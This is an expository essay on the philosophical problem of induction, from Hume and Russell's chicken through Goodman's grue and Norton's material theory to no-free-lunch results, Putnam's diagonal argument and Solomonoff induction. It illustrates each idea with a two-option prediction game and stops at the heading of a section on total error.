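# When the Past Misleads: Induction and Survival in Environments That Change Their Pattern

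## Why must an agent rely on the past, and what did Hume find wrong with that?

Induction means inferring something about unobserved cases from observed ones. Someone who expects the next loaf of bread to nourish because every earlier loaf did is reasoning inductively, and so is a physicist who extends a law from the bodies she has measured to all bodies. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over what, if anything, justifies that inference. Psychologists, statisticians and biologists face a more practical form of the problem, because environments change and a lesson drawn from old conditions can be useless or fatal in new ones. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Learning and Projectibility* (1994), found it odd that his colleagues so seldom connected induction with learning, since an animal in a changing environment faces much the same problem as a scientist making a forecast.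 A population's behaviour can also come to suit its environment without any member learning anything, if individuals with unsuitable habits die young or leave few offspring.

### A game with two options

A simple game isolates the problem. In each round the environment shows one of two states, A or B, and the agent must choose one before the state appears. An agent that chooses wrongly loses a point in the mild version of the game and dies in the lethal version.

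The game is hard because the agent must choose before the state appears. If the state appeared first, the agent could match it every time, however erratic the environment, just as a walker who sees rain through the window can take an umbrella without a weather forecast. The agent is instead in the position of a farmer who sows in spring, before the summer weather that will determine the crop. All it knows about this particular environment is what happened in earlier rounds. It can ignore them and toss a coin, which will be right about half the time, or always choose A, which amounts to betting that A will keep coming.

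The same error rate does far more harm in the lethal game than in the mild one. An agent that is right in 90 percent of rounds, with its misses falling at random, loses about ten points over a hundred rounds of the mild game. Its chance of surviving a hundred rounds of the lethal game is 0.9 to the hundredth power, or about 1 in 38,000. Raising its accuracy to 99 percent raises that chance to only 37 percent. An agent in the lethal game also cannot learn from its own mistakes, because the first one kills it.

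An environment's pattern is the rule that determines its states, or their probabilities, over the whole sequence, including future rounds. The agent observes only the beginning of the sequence, which is its record. If the record is ten As, the next ten rounds, each either A or B, could run in 1,024 different ways. All of them are compatible with the record, and in exactly half of them the eleventh state is B.

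### Hume's argument

Almost anyone would choose A in round eleven. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what supports such choices.

Hume began by dividing the objects of inquiry into relations of ideas, such as the truths of geometry, which we can establish by thinking alone, and matters of fact. Thinking alone cannot establish a matter of fact, because its opposite is always conceivable. For example, "the sun will not rise tomorrow" is intelligible and contains no contradiction. To form beliefs about matters of fact beyond present perception and memory, we rely on cause and effect, which we learn only from experience. Even with perfect reason, Adam on his first day could not have told from the look of water that it would suffocate him.

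So far this is only a case for paying attention. Hume asks what entitles us to draw conclusions from experience at all. Past loaves nourished me, and I expect similar loaves to nourish me, but the second proposition does not follow from the first without a further premise. Hume had stated the premise needed in an earlier version of the argument, in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, part of his *Treatise* of 1739. It says that cases we have not experienced must resemble those we have, and that the course of nature stays the same. Philosophers now usually call this the uniformity principle. Hume then considered the two ways one might try to establish it.

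Pure reasoning cannot prove the principle that the future will resemble the past, because denying it does not lead to a contradiction. Hume imagined something that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every other way, yet tastes of salt or burns like fire. That would be astonishing, but it would not be contradictory. A sequence of ten As followed by a B is not contradictory either, and it would not even be astonishing.

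The other way is to argue from experience that nature will go on being uniform because it has been uniform so far. But this argument infers unobserved cases from observed ones, so it assumes the uniformity principle it is meant to establish. Hume called this "evidently going in a circle".

Hume also argued that appealing to a hidden power in bread doesn't justify expecting the next loaf to nourish us. Even if earlier loaves nourished because of such a power, experience shows at most that those particular loaves had it at the time. We would still have to assume that the next thing that looks like bread has it too, and that is the same kind of assumption we were trying to justify.

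Hume argued that the record and logic together give no support to A without a premise about how the future relates to the past, and that nobody can establish that premise without already relying on it. He did not show that B is coming, or that A and B are equally likely. Concluding that induction lacks justification takes a further step. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), sets out that step as a separate premise and reports that some scholars, including Don Garrett and David Owen, think Hume never took it. On their reading, he was making a psychological claim that reasoning does not produce our expectations, though most readers have taken him for a sceptic.

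More sophisticated methods don't escape Hume's argument. In *The Problem of Induction*, the American philosopher Wesley Salmon restated it to cover any inference whose conclusion goes beyond the content of its premises. A theory that only summarised past observations would be useless for prediction, so the argument applies to every useful theory.

### The counter-inductivist

The idea that we can trust induction because it has worked is very hard to give up, and some philosophers have defended it. Max Black pointed out that the argument "this rule has mostly worked, so it will work next time" is not circular in the ordinary way, since its conclusion is not one of its premises. The argument only uses the rule it is meant to support.

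Salmon answered with the counter-inductivist, who looks at what has mostly happened and predicts the opposite. In a long run of As, she chooses B every time and loses every time. She can reply that her method has nearly always failed, so, by her method, it will succeed in the next round. Her argument has the same form as Black's and starts from the same facts, because the rounds in which induction succeeded are the rounds in which she failed. If an argument that follows a rule were enough to support that rule, both rules would have support, although they give opposite advice. Salmon (1957), in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?*, had earlier imagined someone who accepts that induction has done well and concludes that its luck is running out.

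The usual reply is that we have good reason to distrust counter-induction and none to distrust induction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* treats a way of reasoning as innocent until proven guilty, and argues against counter-induction on the grounds that it has typically led to false conclusions. This fairly describes how people who already reason inductively should regard a counter-inductivist, but it won't persuade her, because past failure counts against a rule only for someone who expects the future to be like the past. Henderson reports that David Papineau accepts this. In his view, the argument shows that our inductive beliefs are coherent, and was never meant to convert anybody.

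In the lethal game, a run of As would kill the counter-inductivist in the second round. Her death would end the debate with her and leave only people who choose A, but the environment's next outcome does not depend on who is left.

### Weights before evidence

Perhaps the agent is asking for too much. It has no need of a proof that A will come up in round eleven if it can show that A is likely. The standard tool here is Bayes' rule, named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject appeared in 1764. The learner gives each possible pattern H a weight before it has made any observations. These starting weights are its prior. After seeing evidence E it revises them:

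p(H | E) = p(E | H) × p(H) / p(E)

Patterns that made the evidence probable gain weight, and the others lose it.

Two such learners can draw different conclusions from the record of ten As. The first assumes that every round is an independent draw with the same unknown chance of A, and initially treats all possible values of that chance as equally likely. After n As in N rounds, its probability that the next state is A is (n + 1)/(N + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. For ten As out of ten, that is 11/12, or about 92 percent. The second learner initially gives equal weight to every possible sequence of As and Bs. Ten As rule out all the sequences that begin differently, but the rest are split evenly between A and B in round eleven. This learner's probability of A is therefore one half, and it would still be one half after a million As.

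Both have followed Bayes' rule correctly and differ only in their priors. The record cannot be used to determine which prior was right to start with, and Henderson notes that philosophers have largely given up looking for one justified by reason alone. The mathematics does give Hume's missing premise a precise place, in the prior.

### Four kinds of trouble

Hume's argument applies to every environment, but how much harm a learner suffers depends on the one it is in. There are four cases to distinguish.

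| Case | Example in the two-option game | What further rounds can do |
|---|---|---|
| A stable pattern not yet learned | AAB, repeated for ever, when the agent has seen two rounds | Bring the pattern to light |
| Random noise around a stable pattern | A with a chance of 80 percent in every round | Sharpen the estimate of 80 percent, but never remove the misses |
| Change that follows a higher regularity | Ten As, ten Bs, ten As and so on, like seasons | Bring the cycle to light, once the agent has lived through enough of it |
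| Change that nothing observed so far indicates | A for a thousand rounds, then B for ever | Nothing until the change has come |

In *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025) illustrate several of these differences with the example of a bakery. A customer who has tried its croissants once doesn't yet know how good they are on average, but can learn this by trying more. The croissants also vary a little from day to day, so the customer can't predict exactly how good the next one will be, however many they have tried. When the bakery hires a new pastry chef, much of what the customer has learned is out of date.

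The cases call for opposite responses, but a single surprise can belong to any of them. If the chance of A is a steady 80 percent, the best policy is to choose A every time and accept being wrong when B occurs. An agent that reacts to each surprise by copying the last state it saw will be right in only 68 percent of rounds. But if the B marks a real change, copying it is right. Psychologists describe the choice in terms of a learning rate, the fraction of each prediction error by which the learner corrects its next prediction. In a stable environment, the learning rate should shrink as experience accumulates. In the model from *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, strong evidence of a sudden jump raises the rate back towards 1, whatever its previous value, because the learner has to start again.

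Laplace's rule copes with the first two kinds of trouble, so long as the pattern is a fixed chance of A. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the observations does not affect their probability. Henderson describes this as a natural way to formalise Hume's premise that the past resembles the future. A learner who assumes exchangeability ignores order, so it gives A a probability of one half both after five As followed by five Bs and after ten rounds of strict alternation. The rule does worse when the pattern changes. If a thousand As are followed only by Bs, the learner keeps choosing A, and losing, until it has seen a thousand Bs. Suppes likewise objected that when learning models average over their whole history, the average hardly moves after many observations, which can be disastrous in a changing environment.

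The difference between the last two cases depends partly on what the agent has worked out. A pattern change is a point after which a rule that fitted all earlier observations no longer fits. In round eleven of the seasonal environment, an agent that has settled on "always A" meets a pattern change, but one that knows the cycle does not. The higher regularity can also be probabilistic. According to *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, much of the psychological work on sudden changes has used models that assume the rate of these changes is known. A customer in such a model can't tell when the pastry chef will leave, but knows roughly how often chefs leave. In the fourth case the agent doesn't know even that. The standard illustration is Bertrand Russell's chicken, whose farmer feeds it every day until the day he wrings its neck. Nelson Goodman's invented colour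 "grue" involves a similar switch.

An agent can't look up which environment it is in, and it can't always tell from the first ten rounds. The seasonal environment and the one that switches after a thousand rounds both open with ten As, and the noisy one does so about one time in nine.

### Justification, success and action

The question "Is it right to rely on the past?" combines at least three others: whether anything justifies induction, whether induction will succeed, and what an agent should do if it can show neither.

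The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson held that being reasonable about matters of fact simply means fitting one's beliefs to the inductive evidence, so it is confused to ask whether induction is reasonable. He thought that whether induction will keep working in our universe is a separate, factual question. Salmon thought Strawson's account of reasonableness established very little. "Reasonable" can mean that a belief conforms to accepted rules or that a method suits one's aims, and showing that induction is reasonable in the first sense leaves open whether it is any good for finding things out.

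The game supports both of them. An agent that chooses A in round 1,001, after a thousand As, has reasoned as Strawson requires but is wrong, while one that picks B on a whim is right without any justification. Suppes went further and argued that a relatively stable environment, like the one the dinosaurs enjoyed for millions of years, helps prediction much more than scientific method does. If so, a learner's success depends more on its environment than on how well it reasons.

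Hume never proposed that anyone should stop learning from experience. "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point," he wrote, but as a philosopher he wanted to see the foundation for it. He observed that infants and animals learn from experience without any argument, and he attributed the habit to custom. Custom explains why people choose A in round eleven, but not whether they should, and players cannot abstain while they decide. A vindication might help here. Salmon borrowed this term from Herbert Feigl for a demonstration that a policy suits a given aim, which need not include any promise that the policy will work. Hans Reichenbach and, more recently, Gerhard Schurz have tried to vindicate induction by arguing that if any method of prediction can succeed, an inductive one can.

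## How can a perfect track record mislead?

Russell's chicken, killed by the farmer who had fed it every day, is the best-known example of an animal misled by custom. In later versions the bird is usually a turkey killed just before Thanksgiving, a date known to the people on the farm but not to the turkey. In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell (1912) wrote that the chicken would have benefited from "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature". It is not obvious what those views would have been, because nothing in the chicken's experience counted against its expectation of being fed.

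### The last evening

Suppose the farmer feeds the chicken every day for 364 days and kills it on day 365. Under Laplace's rule, the chicken's confidence in the next meal after n feedings in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Its confidence is 2/3 after the first feeding and reaches its highest value, 365/366 or about 99.7 percent, on the evening of day 364.

A more cautious rule of the same kind would not have helped. Laplace's rule belongs to a family that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described. If n1 of the first n rounds were As, the probability that the next round is also an A is

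(n1 + λ/2)/(n + λ)

The larger the number λ (lambda), the less experience changes the learner's predictions. The learner acts as if it had seen λ imaginary rounds, half of them As, before the first real one. Setting λ to 2 gives Laplace's rule. If λ is 0, the learner takes the frequency it has observed as the probability for the next round, so a single feeding makes it certain of the next. As λ grows without limit, the probability approaches one half whatever the learner has observed, which matches the learner who gives every sequence equal weight.

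| λ | After 1 feeding | After 10 feedings | After 364 feedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 (Laplace) | 66.7% | 91.7% | 99.7% |
| 20 | 52.4% | 66.7% | 97.4% |
| 200 | 50.2% | 52.4% | 82.3% |

A larger λ slows the rise in confidence, but no finite λ turns it into a fall.

These rules justify less confidence about the distant future. Under Laplace's rule, the probability of m more feedings in a row is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). On the last evening the chicken is therefore 99.7 percent sure of its next meal but only about 50 percent sure of another 364. As m grows, the probability shrinks towards zero, so the chicken never comes to believe that the feedings will go on for ever. In *On Induction*, the chapter in which the chicken appears, Russell proposed a stronger principle, that enough favourable cases, with no failures, make a general law nearly certain. A learner can reach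 that conclusion only if its prior gives the law a probability above zero, and the prior behind Laplace's rule does not.

Russell also held that a probability is always relative to certain data. Someone who has seen a great many white swans may soundly conclude that all swans are probably white, and the discovery of a black one doesn't show that the reasoning was bad. Learning that colour varies a lot within animal species would change the estimate, but only because it is a new datum. By this standard, the chicken may have reasoned well from what little it knew. But Russell's view doesn't explain why the right figure on those data was 99.7 percent rather than the 82.3 percent given by another member of Carnap's family.

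### One record, two patterns

Bayes' rule shows more exactly what the feedings cannot do. Take two patterns, "fed every day" and "fed until day 365". Under the first, the farmer never stops. Under the second, he feeds the chicken for 364 days and kills it on the next. If E is the record of the first 364 days, dividing Bayes' rule for one pattern by Bayes' rule for the other gives

p(every day | E) / p(until 365 | E) = [p(E | every day) / p(E | until 365)] × [p(every day) / p(until 365)]

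The record has a probability of 1 under both patterns, so the ratio in the first bracket is 1 and the evidence leaves the odds unchanged. A chicken that starts out thinking endless feeding is a thousand times more likely than death on day 365 still thinks so on the last evening, and one that starts with even odds still has even odds.

The feedings do rule out earlier dates of death. Suppose a chicken gives "fed every day" a weight of 50 percent and divides the other 50 percent equally among deaths on each of days 1 to 1,000. By the evening before it dies on day 365, it has ruled out 364 of those dates. The weight of "fed every day" has risen from 50 percent to about 61 percent, and the weight of death on day 365 has risen by the same factor, from 0.05 percent to about 0.061 percent.

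With a different prior, each feeding in the same record makes a chicken less confident of the next. Suppose the chicken is sure that the farmer will kill it within 365 days and thinks every day equally likely. After 300 feedings, 65 possible dates remain, so its chance of dying the next day is 1 in 65. That chance rises to 1 in 2 after 363 feedings, and after 364 death is certain.

A chicken's own record is poor evidence of whether it will be killed, because every living chicken, including one that will be killed tomorrow, has survived every day so far. To find out what eventually happens to chickens, it would have to observe others.

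### Grue

The general point was familiar long before Russell. Norton (2006), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, quotes the logician W. Stanley Jevons, who warned in 1874 that a law may hold without exception up to some point and then break down. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that always betting on constancy is incomplete advice for avoiding this difficulty, because what counts as constancy depends on how one describes the observations.

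Goodman defined his invented word "grue" in terms of some future time t. A thing is grue if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. A grue emerald doesn't have to change colour at t. If all emeralds are grue, the ones not examined before t are blue.

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The rule "all observed emeralds have been X, so all emeralds are X" therefore supports two conclusions that disagree about every emerald first examined after t.

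The same problem arises in the two-option game. Call a round C if it shows A in the first thousand rounds or B after that, and call it D otherwise. An environment that shows A a thousand times and then B forever shows C in every round. An environment that always shows A switches from C to D in round 1,001. After a thousand As, Laplace's rule gives A a probability of 1,001/1,002 if the learner has been counting As, but gives B the same probability if the learner has been counting Cs. The rule therefore can't make a prediction until someone decides what to count.

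Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words the speaker starts with. This was his answer to most people's first reaction, which is that "grue" is a cheat because its definition mentions a date and the meaning of "green" does not. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", since green things would be those that are grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. That definition has exactly the same form as our definition of "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue".

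Richard Swinburne found a difference between "green" and "grue" that survives the translation. We can tell whether something is green without knowing what time it is, but we can't tell whether it is grue. He proposed that when the two kinds of predicate give conflicting predictions, we should project the kind we can apply without knowing the time. His rule captures what feels wrong with "grue", but it doesn't reliably predict what will happen. The chicken could tell whether it had been fed without consulting a calendar, and projecting that property led it to expect breakfast on day 365, although the true pattern had a date in it.

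Goodman's own solution was to keep using the predicate that is better entrenched, which is "green", because people have successfully projected it many times and "grue" hardly ever. This describes our practice well, and Goodman thought that describing good practice was the proper task, much as we justify rules of deduction by their fit with the deductions we accept. But entrenchment gives little help to an agent worried that a pattern will change, because before t, anyone who had projected "grue" would have been right as often as people who projected "green". The chicken's predicate had also succeeded 364 times before it failed.

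If the evidence can't separate green from grue, the remaining option is to find a reason to give grue a low prior. Neth's *Random Emeralds* derives one from the assumptions that we draw the emeralds at random and that whether an emerald is green is independent of when we observe it. Together these imply exchangeability, meaning that every order of a given number of green and blue emeralds has the same prior probability.

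Suppose we will draw ten emeralds, and the grue hypothesis is that the first five are green and the last five blue. Five green and five blue emeralds can be drawn in 252 different colour orders. Only one fits the hypothesis, so its prior can be at most 1/252. With fifty emeralds, again with only the first five green, the limit is 1/2,118,760. "All green" has no such limit, because fifty green emeralds have only one order of colours. The argument doesn't work equally well in reverse, because whether a green emerald counts as grue depends on how early we draw it.

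This asymmetry is real, but it depends on the two assumptions, which Neth treats as conditions on a learner's prior, not as facts about the world. Neth also gives cases where they fail, such as getting emeralds from a shady dealer who takes bets on the colour of the next one, or digging for them where the green ones lie closer to the surface. The chicken's situation is similar. If its 365 days came in random order, the prior probability that the only day without food is the last would be at most 1 in 365. But the chicken gets older each day, and the farmer decides when to kill it largely by its age.

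### What the chicken needed to know

The chicken lacked a fact about farming. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton (2021) argues that facts about a particular subject license inductive inferences, and that no universal rule does. He points out that we readily infer "all men are mortal" from "some men are mortal", but not "all men are Greeks" from "some men are Greeks". The two inferences have the same form, but biology supports only the first, since members of a species generally share features like mortality.

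Sample size can matter surprisingly little. Marie Curie had only a tenth of a gram of radium chloride when she announced what its crystals look like in general. Norton (2014) explains in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference* that she could rely on a nineteenth-century finding that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. She still took a risk, because some substances form more than one type of crystal. All the radium chloride she had seen was also in Paris, but no fact of chemistry justified concluding that all radium chloride is there.

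Norton's other main example is the puzzle of what number follows 1, 3, 5, 7, which has no answer as it stands. The next number could be 9, if these are the odd numbers, or 11, if they are the odd primes with 1 added at the start. It could also be 2, if they are the digits in the decimal expansion of 359/2,645.

It does have one if the numbers are the distances that a falling body covers in successive equal intervals of time, as they were for Galileo. Galileo had no standard unit of time, and his result seemed to hold whichever interval he chose. Doubling the interval, for instance, gives 1 + 3, 5 + 7 and 9 + 11, or 4, 12 and 20, which are again in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5. Norton shows how much this one fact excludes. If the law must hold for every choice of unit, the distance covered in interval t has to be proportional to

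t^p − (t − 1)^p

for some positive number p. The second distance divided by the first is then 2^p − 1. Galileo's first two numbers make that ratio 3, so p is 2, and the rest of the odd numbers follow. Two observations are enough, given the right fact about falling bodies.

Norton answers Goodman in the same way. Crystallographers worked hard to discover which properties of a mineral carry over from one sample to all the others. "Grue" is not among them, and Norton suspects that "green" isn't either. All emeralds are green because gemologists reserve the name for beryl that impurities have coloured green. A determined sceptic can replace the terms of crystallography, and then those of the rest of science, with grue-like ones. Norton argues that we then can't rule out that the sceptic is describing the same facts in a different notation. If some difference remains, nobody can express it, so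 we shouldn't expect to detect it with any account of induction.

According to the theory, the chicken's prediction should rest on why the farmer feeds it rather than on how many times he has done so. A farmer who raises chickens for meat feeds them until they are big enough to slaughter, so 364 good meals are a sign that slaughter is near. A hen kept for her eggs could expect the same meals to continue as long as she kept laying. Norton argues similarly that we are entitled to expect the climate to keep warming because of what climate science has found out about the causes, and that a general principle that trends persist adds nothing.

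A Bayesian could accept all of this and put the knowledge of farming into the prior. Norton thinks the probabilities are then superfluous, because the facts already justify the conclusion. He also thinks probabilities can mislead when there are no facts to put in. A chicken with no evidence about when it will die might spread its probability evenly over a thousand possible dates. It would then be 99.9 percent sure of surviving any given date, even before the farmer had fed it once. Norton considers this move from no evidence to near certainty a fallacy, which arises because probabilities must add up to 1.

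### Where do the facts come from?

The chicken would have to learn about farming somehow, perhaps by seeing the farmer kill older birds. It must then assume that he will treat it the same way, which is another induction and needs another fact to license it. Norton's critics have raised this objection in several forms. Norton reports John Worrall's complaint that the chain of licensing facts must include an initial generalisation, which still needs a justification. Thomas Kelly imagined the moment just before someone gains their first piece of inductive knowledge. At that point they have only particular observations and what follows from them, and Kelly doubted that any of these could license a first induction.

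Norton replies that people can start with a guess. They adopt the licensing fact as a hypothesis and draw the inference, but they must later find independent support for the hypothesis or give the inference up. Norton (2025), in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, compares the hypothesis to the scaffolding that holds up the stones of an arch until they can support one another. Astronomers in the tradition of Ptolemy worked out the distances to the planets by supposing that the planets' spheres fit together as closely as possible, but this supposition never gained independent support. Copernicus's supposition that the planets circle the sun also yielded distances, and it later gained support from Newton's mechanics.

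Norton also uses the arch to answer the worry that each licensing fact needs a still more general one behind it. Archaeologists have used objects of known age to check and calibrate radiocarbon dating, and they use radiocarbon dating to check their historical methods. Each supports the other, and neither has to be more general. Norton accepts that this is circular. In his view, a circle is harmful only if it produces a contradiction or leaves the matter undecided, and scientists routinely deal with both by revising a claim or collecting more evidence.

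The philosopher Raphael Scholl asked for further assurance that the circles in a mature science are harmless. Norton replied in 2026 that only exploring the whole science could provide it. No single person can do that, but scientists have much to gain from exposing an unsupported part of their field, so he takes a science's long stability as strong evidence that no such part exists. This is also an argument from a good track record, but it's better than the chicken's because we know why a flaw would probably have come to light. Still, it concerns how well the parts of a science support one another now, and the observations in the arch all come from before t, however well they fit together.

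Norton accepts that an induction succeeds only if the world is hospitable to it, which it may not be, so he claims no guarantee about the future. He argues that Hume's circle threatens anyone who tries to justify a universal rule of induction, and that he relies on no such rule. His account explains well how people who already know a good deal can choose between green and grue. It helps less with the first inductive step, which rests on a guess until evidence supports it, and a chicken that guesses wrong may be dead before then.

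An agent in the two-option game is worse off than the chicken because it sees only As and Bs, while the chicken could investigate the farm. Norton says that no inductive logic can determine how the bare sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 continues, and the same would apply to a bare sequence of ten As. The agent can add assumptions in the form of a prior, or look for a learning rule that does well whatever the facts turn out to be.

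## Can any learning rule succeed in every environment?

No learning rule does well on every pattern of As and Bs that an agent might see, because every rule makes the same total number of errors over all possible sequences. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam found a further obstacle, which remains even if the environment follows a rule that a computer could calculate.

### Counting the errors

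A deterministic predictor is a rule that assigns one predicted state to each possible record. The table shows three such rules applied to all eight sequences of a three-round game. One always predicts A. The other two predict A in the first round. After that, one predicts the same state as in the last round, and the other predicts the opposite state, roughly as Salmon's counter-inductivist would.

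| Sequence | Errors of "always A" | Errors of "copy the last state" | Errors of "reverse the last state" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AAB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ABA | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| ABB | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| BAA | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| BAB | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| BBA | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| BBB | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Every column has one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3. The same goes for any deterministic predictor, however clever.

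We can see why by marking each round right or wrong, which gives each sequence a scorecard such as "right, wrong, right". Two different sequences can't have the same scorecard, because in the first round where they differ, the predictor has the same record and so makes the same prediction, which is right for one sequence and wrong for the other. There are eight sequences and eight possible scorecards, so each scorecard occurs exactly once. One has no errors, three have one, three have two, and one has three.

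The proof works for any number of rounds. Over n rounds, the number of sequences on which a predictor makes exactly k errors is

n! / (k! (n − k)!)

Over ten rounds, every deterministic rule makes no errors on one of the 1,024 sequences, one error on ten and five errors on 252. It averages five errors across all the sequences. In the lethal game, it survives all ten rounds on exactly one sequence, and which one depends on the rule.

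Watching the environment first doesn't help. After a thousand As, the next three rounds can still go eight ways, and the same proof applies to those eight sequences. Randomising doesn't lower the average either, because an agent that guesses by tossing a fair coin can expect 1.5 errors on each sequence.

The best-known general results of this kind are David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) summarises them as showing that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible data sets.

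### Equal weights are also a prior

The average number of errors over the eight sequences is the expected number only if each sequence has a probability of 1/8. The count doesn't establish these probabilities, but people often assume them when they conclude from it that no rule can be expected to beat a coin.

This is the prior of the learner who learned nothing even from a million As. Carnap called it m† and rejected it for that reason. It is also the distribution a fair coin produces, so on this reading the theorem means only that nobody can predict a fair coin.

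Rathmanner and Hutter call the equal weighting absurd as a description of the real world, because it implies that even if every raven we have seen was black, the next one is just as likely to be white. They add that the world is full of structure and that exploiting it works well in practice. That may be true, but the evidence for it comes from the past, so using it to justify induction is circular, as Hume argued.

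The theorems therefore give no reason to think that learning will fail, but they do show that a learning rule is expected to do better than coin-flipping only under a prior that favours some sequences over others. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, draws the same lesson for machine learning, that every learning algorithm has a bias that helps it in some circumstances and harms it in others. Sterkenburg also notes, citing a 2021 article written with Peter Grünwald, that the result depends on what counts as success, and that a weak enough standard can be met in every environment. Such a standard could, for instance, require success only in environments that follow a rule, and only in the long run.

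### Putnam's procedure

A sequence is computable if some program can work out the state in any round from the round's number in a finite number of steps. "Always A", the seasonal environment, the binary digits of π, and A for a thousand rounds followed by B for ever are all computable. Most infinite sequences are not, because we can number all the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many infinite sequences to number. Still, a learner that could cope with every computable sequence would cope with any exact rule anyone could write down.

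In 1963 Putnam argued that no such learner can exist if it is itself a program. His target was Carnap's attempt to define, once and for all, how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. Putnam set two requirements for a method of this kind. On any computable sequence, it should eventually give the true next state a probability above one half and keep it there. It should also be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, gives a short proof that no method meets both. It is a procedure that anyone who has the predictor's program can carry out:

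1. Run the predictor on the record so far, which is empty at the start.
2. Write down the opposite of the state it predicts.
3. Add that state to the record and go back to step 1.

The predictor is wrong about the resulting sequence in every round. The sequence is also computable, because its program is the predictor's program with a few extra lines to reverse the output. This kind of construction is called a diagonal argument.

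Suppose an agent uses Laplace's rule, predicts the more probable state and chooses A in a tie. Before the first round A and B are equally probable, so the agent predicts A and the procedure produces B. B is now more probable, so the agent predicts B and the procedure produces A. That restores the tie, and the cycle repeats. The agent is wrong in every round, even though the sequence, BABABA and so on, follows a simple pattern. We could add a test for alternation to the agent's program, but the procedure would then produce a different sequence that defeats the improved version.

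We know from the counting argument that every predictor has a sequence on which it is always wrong, but that sequence might have no pattern. Putnam's sequence follows a pattern hardly more complicated than the predictor itself. The environment doesn't have to react to the agent, because anyone with the program can work out as much of the sequence as they like before the game starts.

Carnap could have replied that some patterns aren't worth learning. Putnam's example was a law that red occupies exactly the prime-numbered positions, and Carnap answered that no physicist would take it seriously. He wanted to consider only laws in which the chance of a state depends on a fixed number of the states just before it. This rules out laws that mention a position in the sequence, including "A up to round 1,000, then B". The restriction therefore excludes the cases that an agent worried about pattern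 changes needs to prepare for.

Putnam thought that scientists escape the argument because they don't extrapolate from data by a fixed rule. They propose hypotheses and predict with the first one on the list that still fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, they will eventually adopt it and never give it up. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, replies that whether scientists escape depends on where the hypotheses come from. If a program generates them, the program and the method together are one computable predictor, and the argument applies to it. If they come from a creative source that no program could imitate, a Bayesian can use the same source.

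In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot describes a machine that avoids part of the problem, but only because it is allowed not to answer. The machine works from a numbered list of all programs. After n rounds, it considers only those numbered up to log₂ n and waits until one of them reproduces the whole record and predicts the next state. Each wrong prediction permanently rules out a program, so the machine makes only about 20 wrong predictions in the first million rounds. On every computable sequence, the share of rounds in which it fails shrinks to zero.

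But some programs run forever without producing anything, and there is no general way to tell which. Until the right program is considered, the machine may wait forever for an answer. If the right program is number 30, this can happen in any of roughly the first billion rounds. An agent in the two-option game has to choose before the state appears. It could set a time limit and guess A when time runs out, but that would make it a computable predictor, and Putnam's procedure would defeat it in every round.

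### Solomonoff's mixture

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner that considers every computable pattern. It gives each one a weight before the first round and then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many patterns and the total must not exceed 1. Solomonoff gave more weight to simpler patterns.

The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed all-purpose computer. A million As have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost always have high complexity, because no description of them is much shorter than the full list. There are far fewer short programs than sequences, so fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a description more than ten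 bits shorter than itself. This is also why a learner that gives all sequences equal weight never learns. It puts more than 99.9 percent of its weight on sequences with almost no pattern to find.

In Solomonoff's scheme, a pattern μ (mu) starts with the weight

2^(−K(μ))

so each extra bit of description halves the weight. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, presents this as a combination of two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the observations, and Occam's razor says to prefer the simplest.

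We can reach nearly the same weights without mentioning simplicity. Suppose we fill a computer's program memory with coin tosses and run it. A particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing at the start, and a particular 20-bit program has about a 1 in a million chance. Sequences with short programs are therefore much more likely to appear as output. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor, because it starts from indifference between programs. But indifference between programs is as much a choice as indifference between sequences, and the two lead to opposite results.

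Unlike Laplace's rule, the scheme also gives "A for ever" a weight above zero. Hutter illustrates the effect with a simpler prior that puts half its weight on "A for ever" and half on the prior behind Laplace's rule. After n As in a row, the probability that A will continue for ever is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the probability of a B in the next round is 1/(n + 2)². Hutter counts this as an advantage because scientists do come to believe general laws. The prior would not have helped Russell's chicken, which on the evening of day 364 would have been 99.7 percent sure that the feedings would never stop. It would have put its chance of dying the next day at 1 in 134,000, compared with 1 in 366 under Laplace's rule.

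### A limit on the total error

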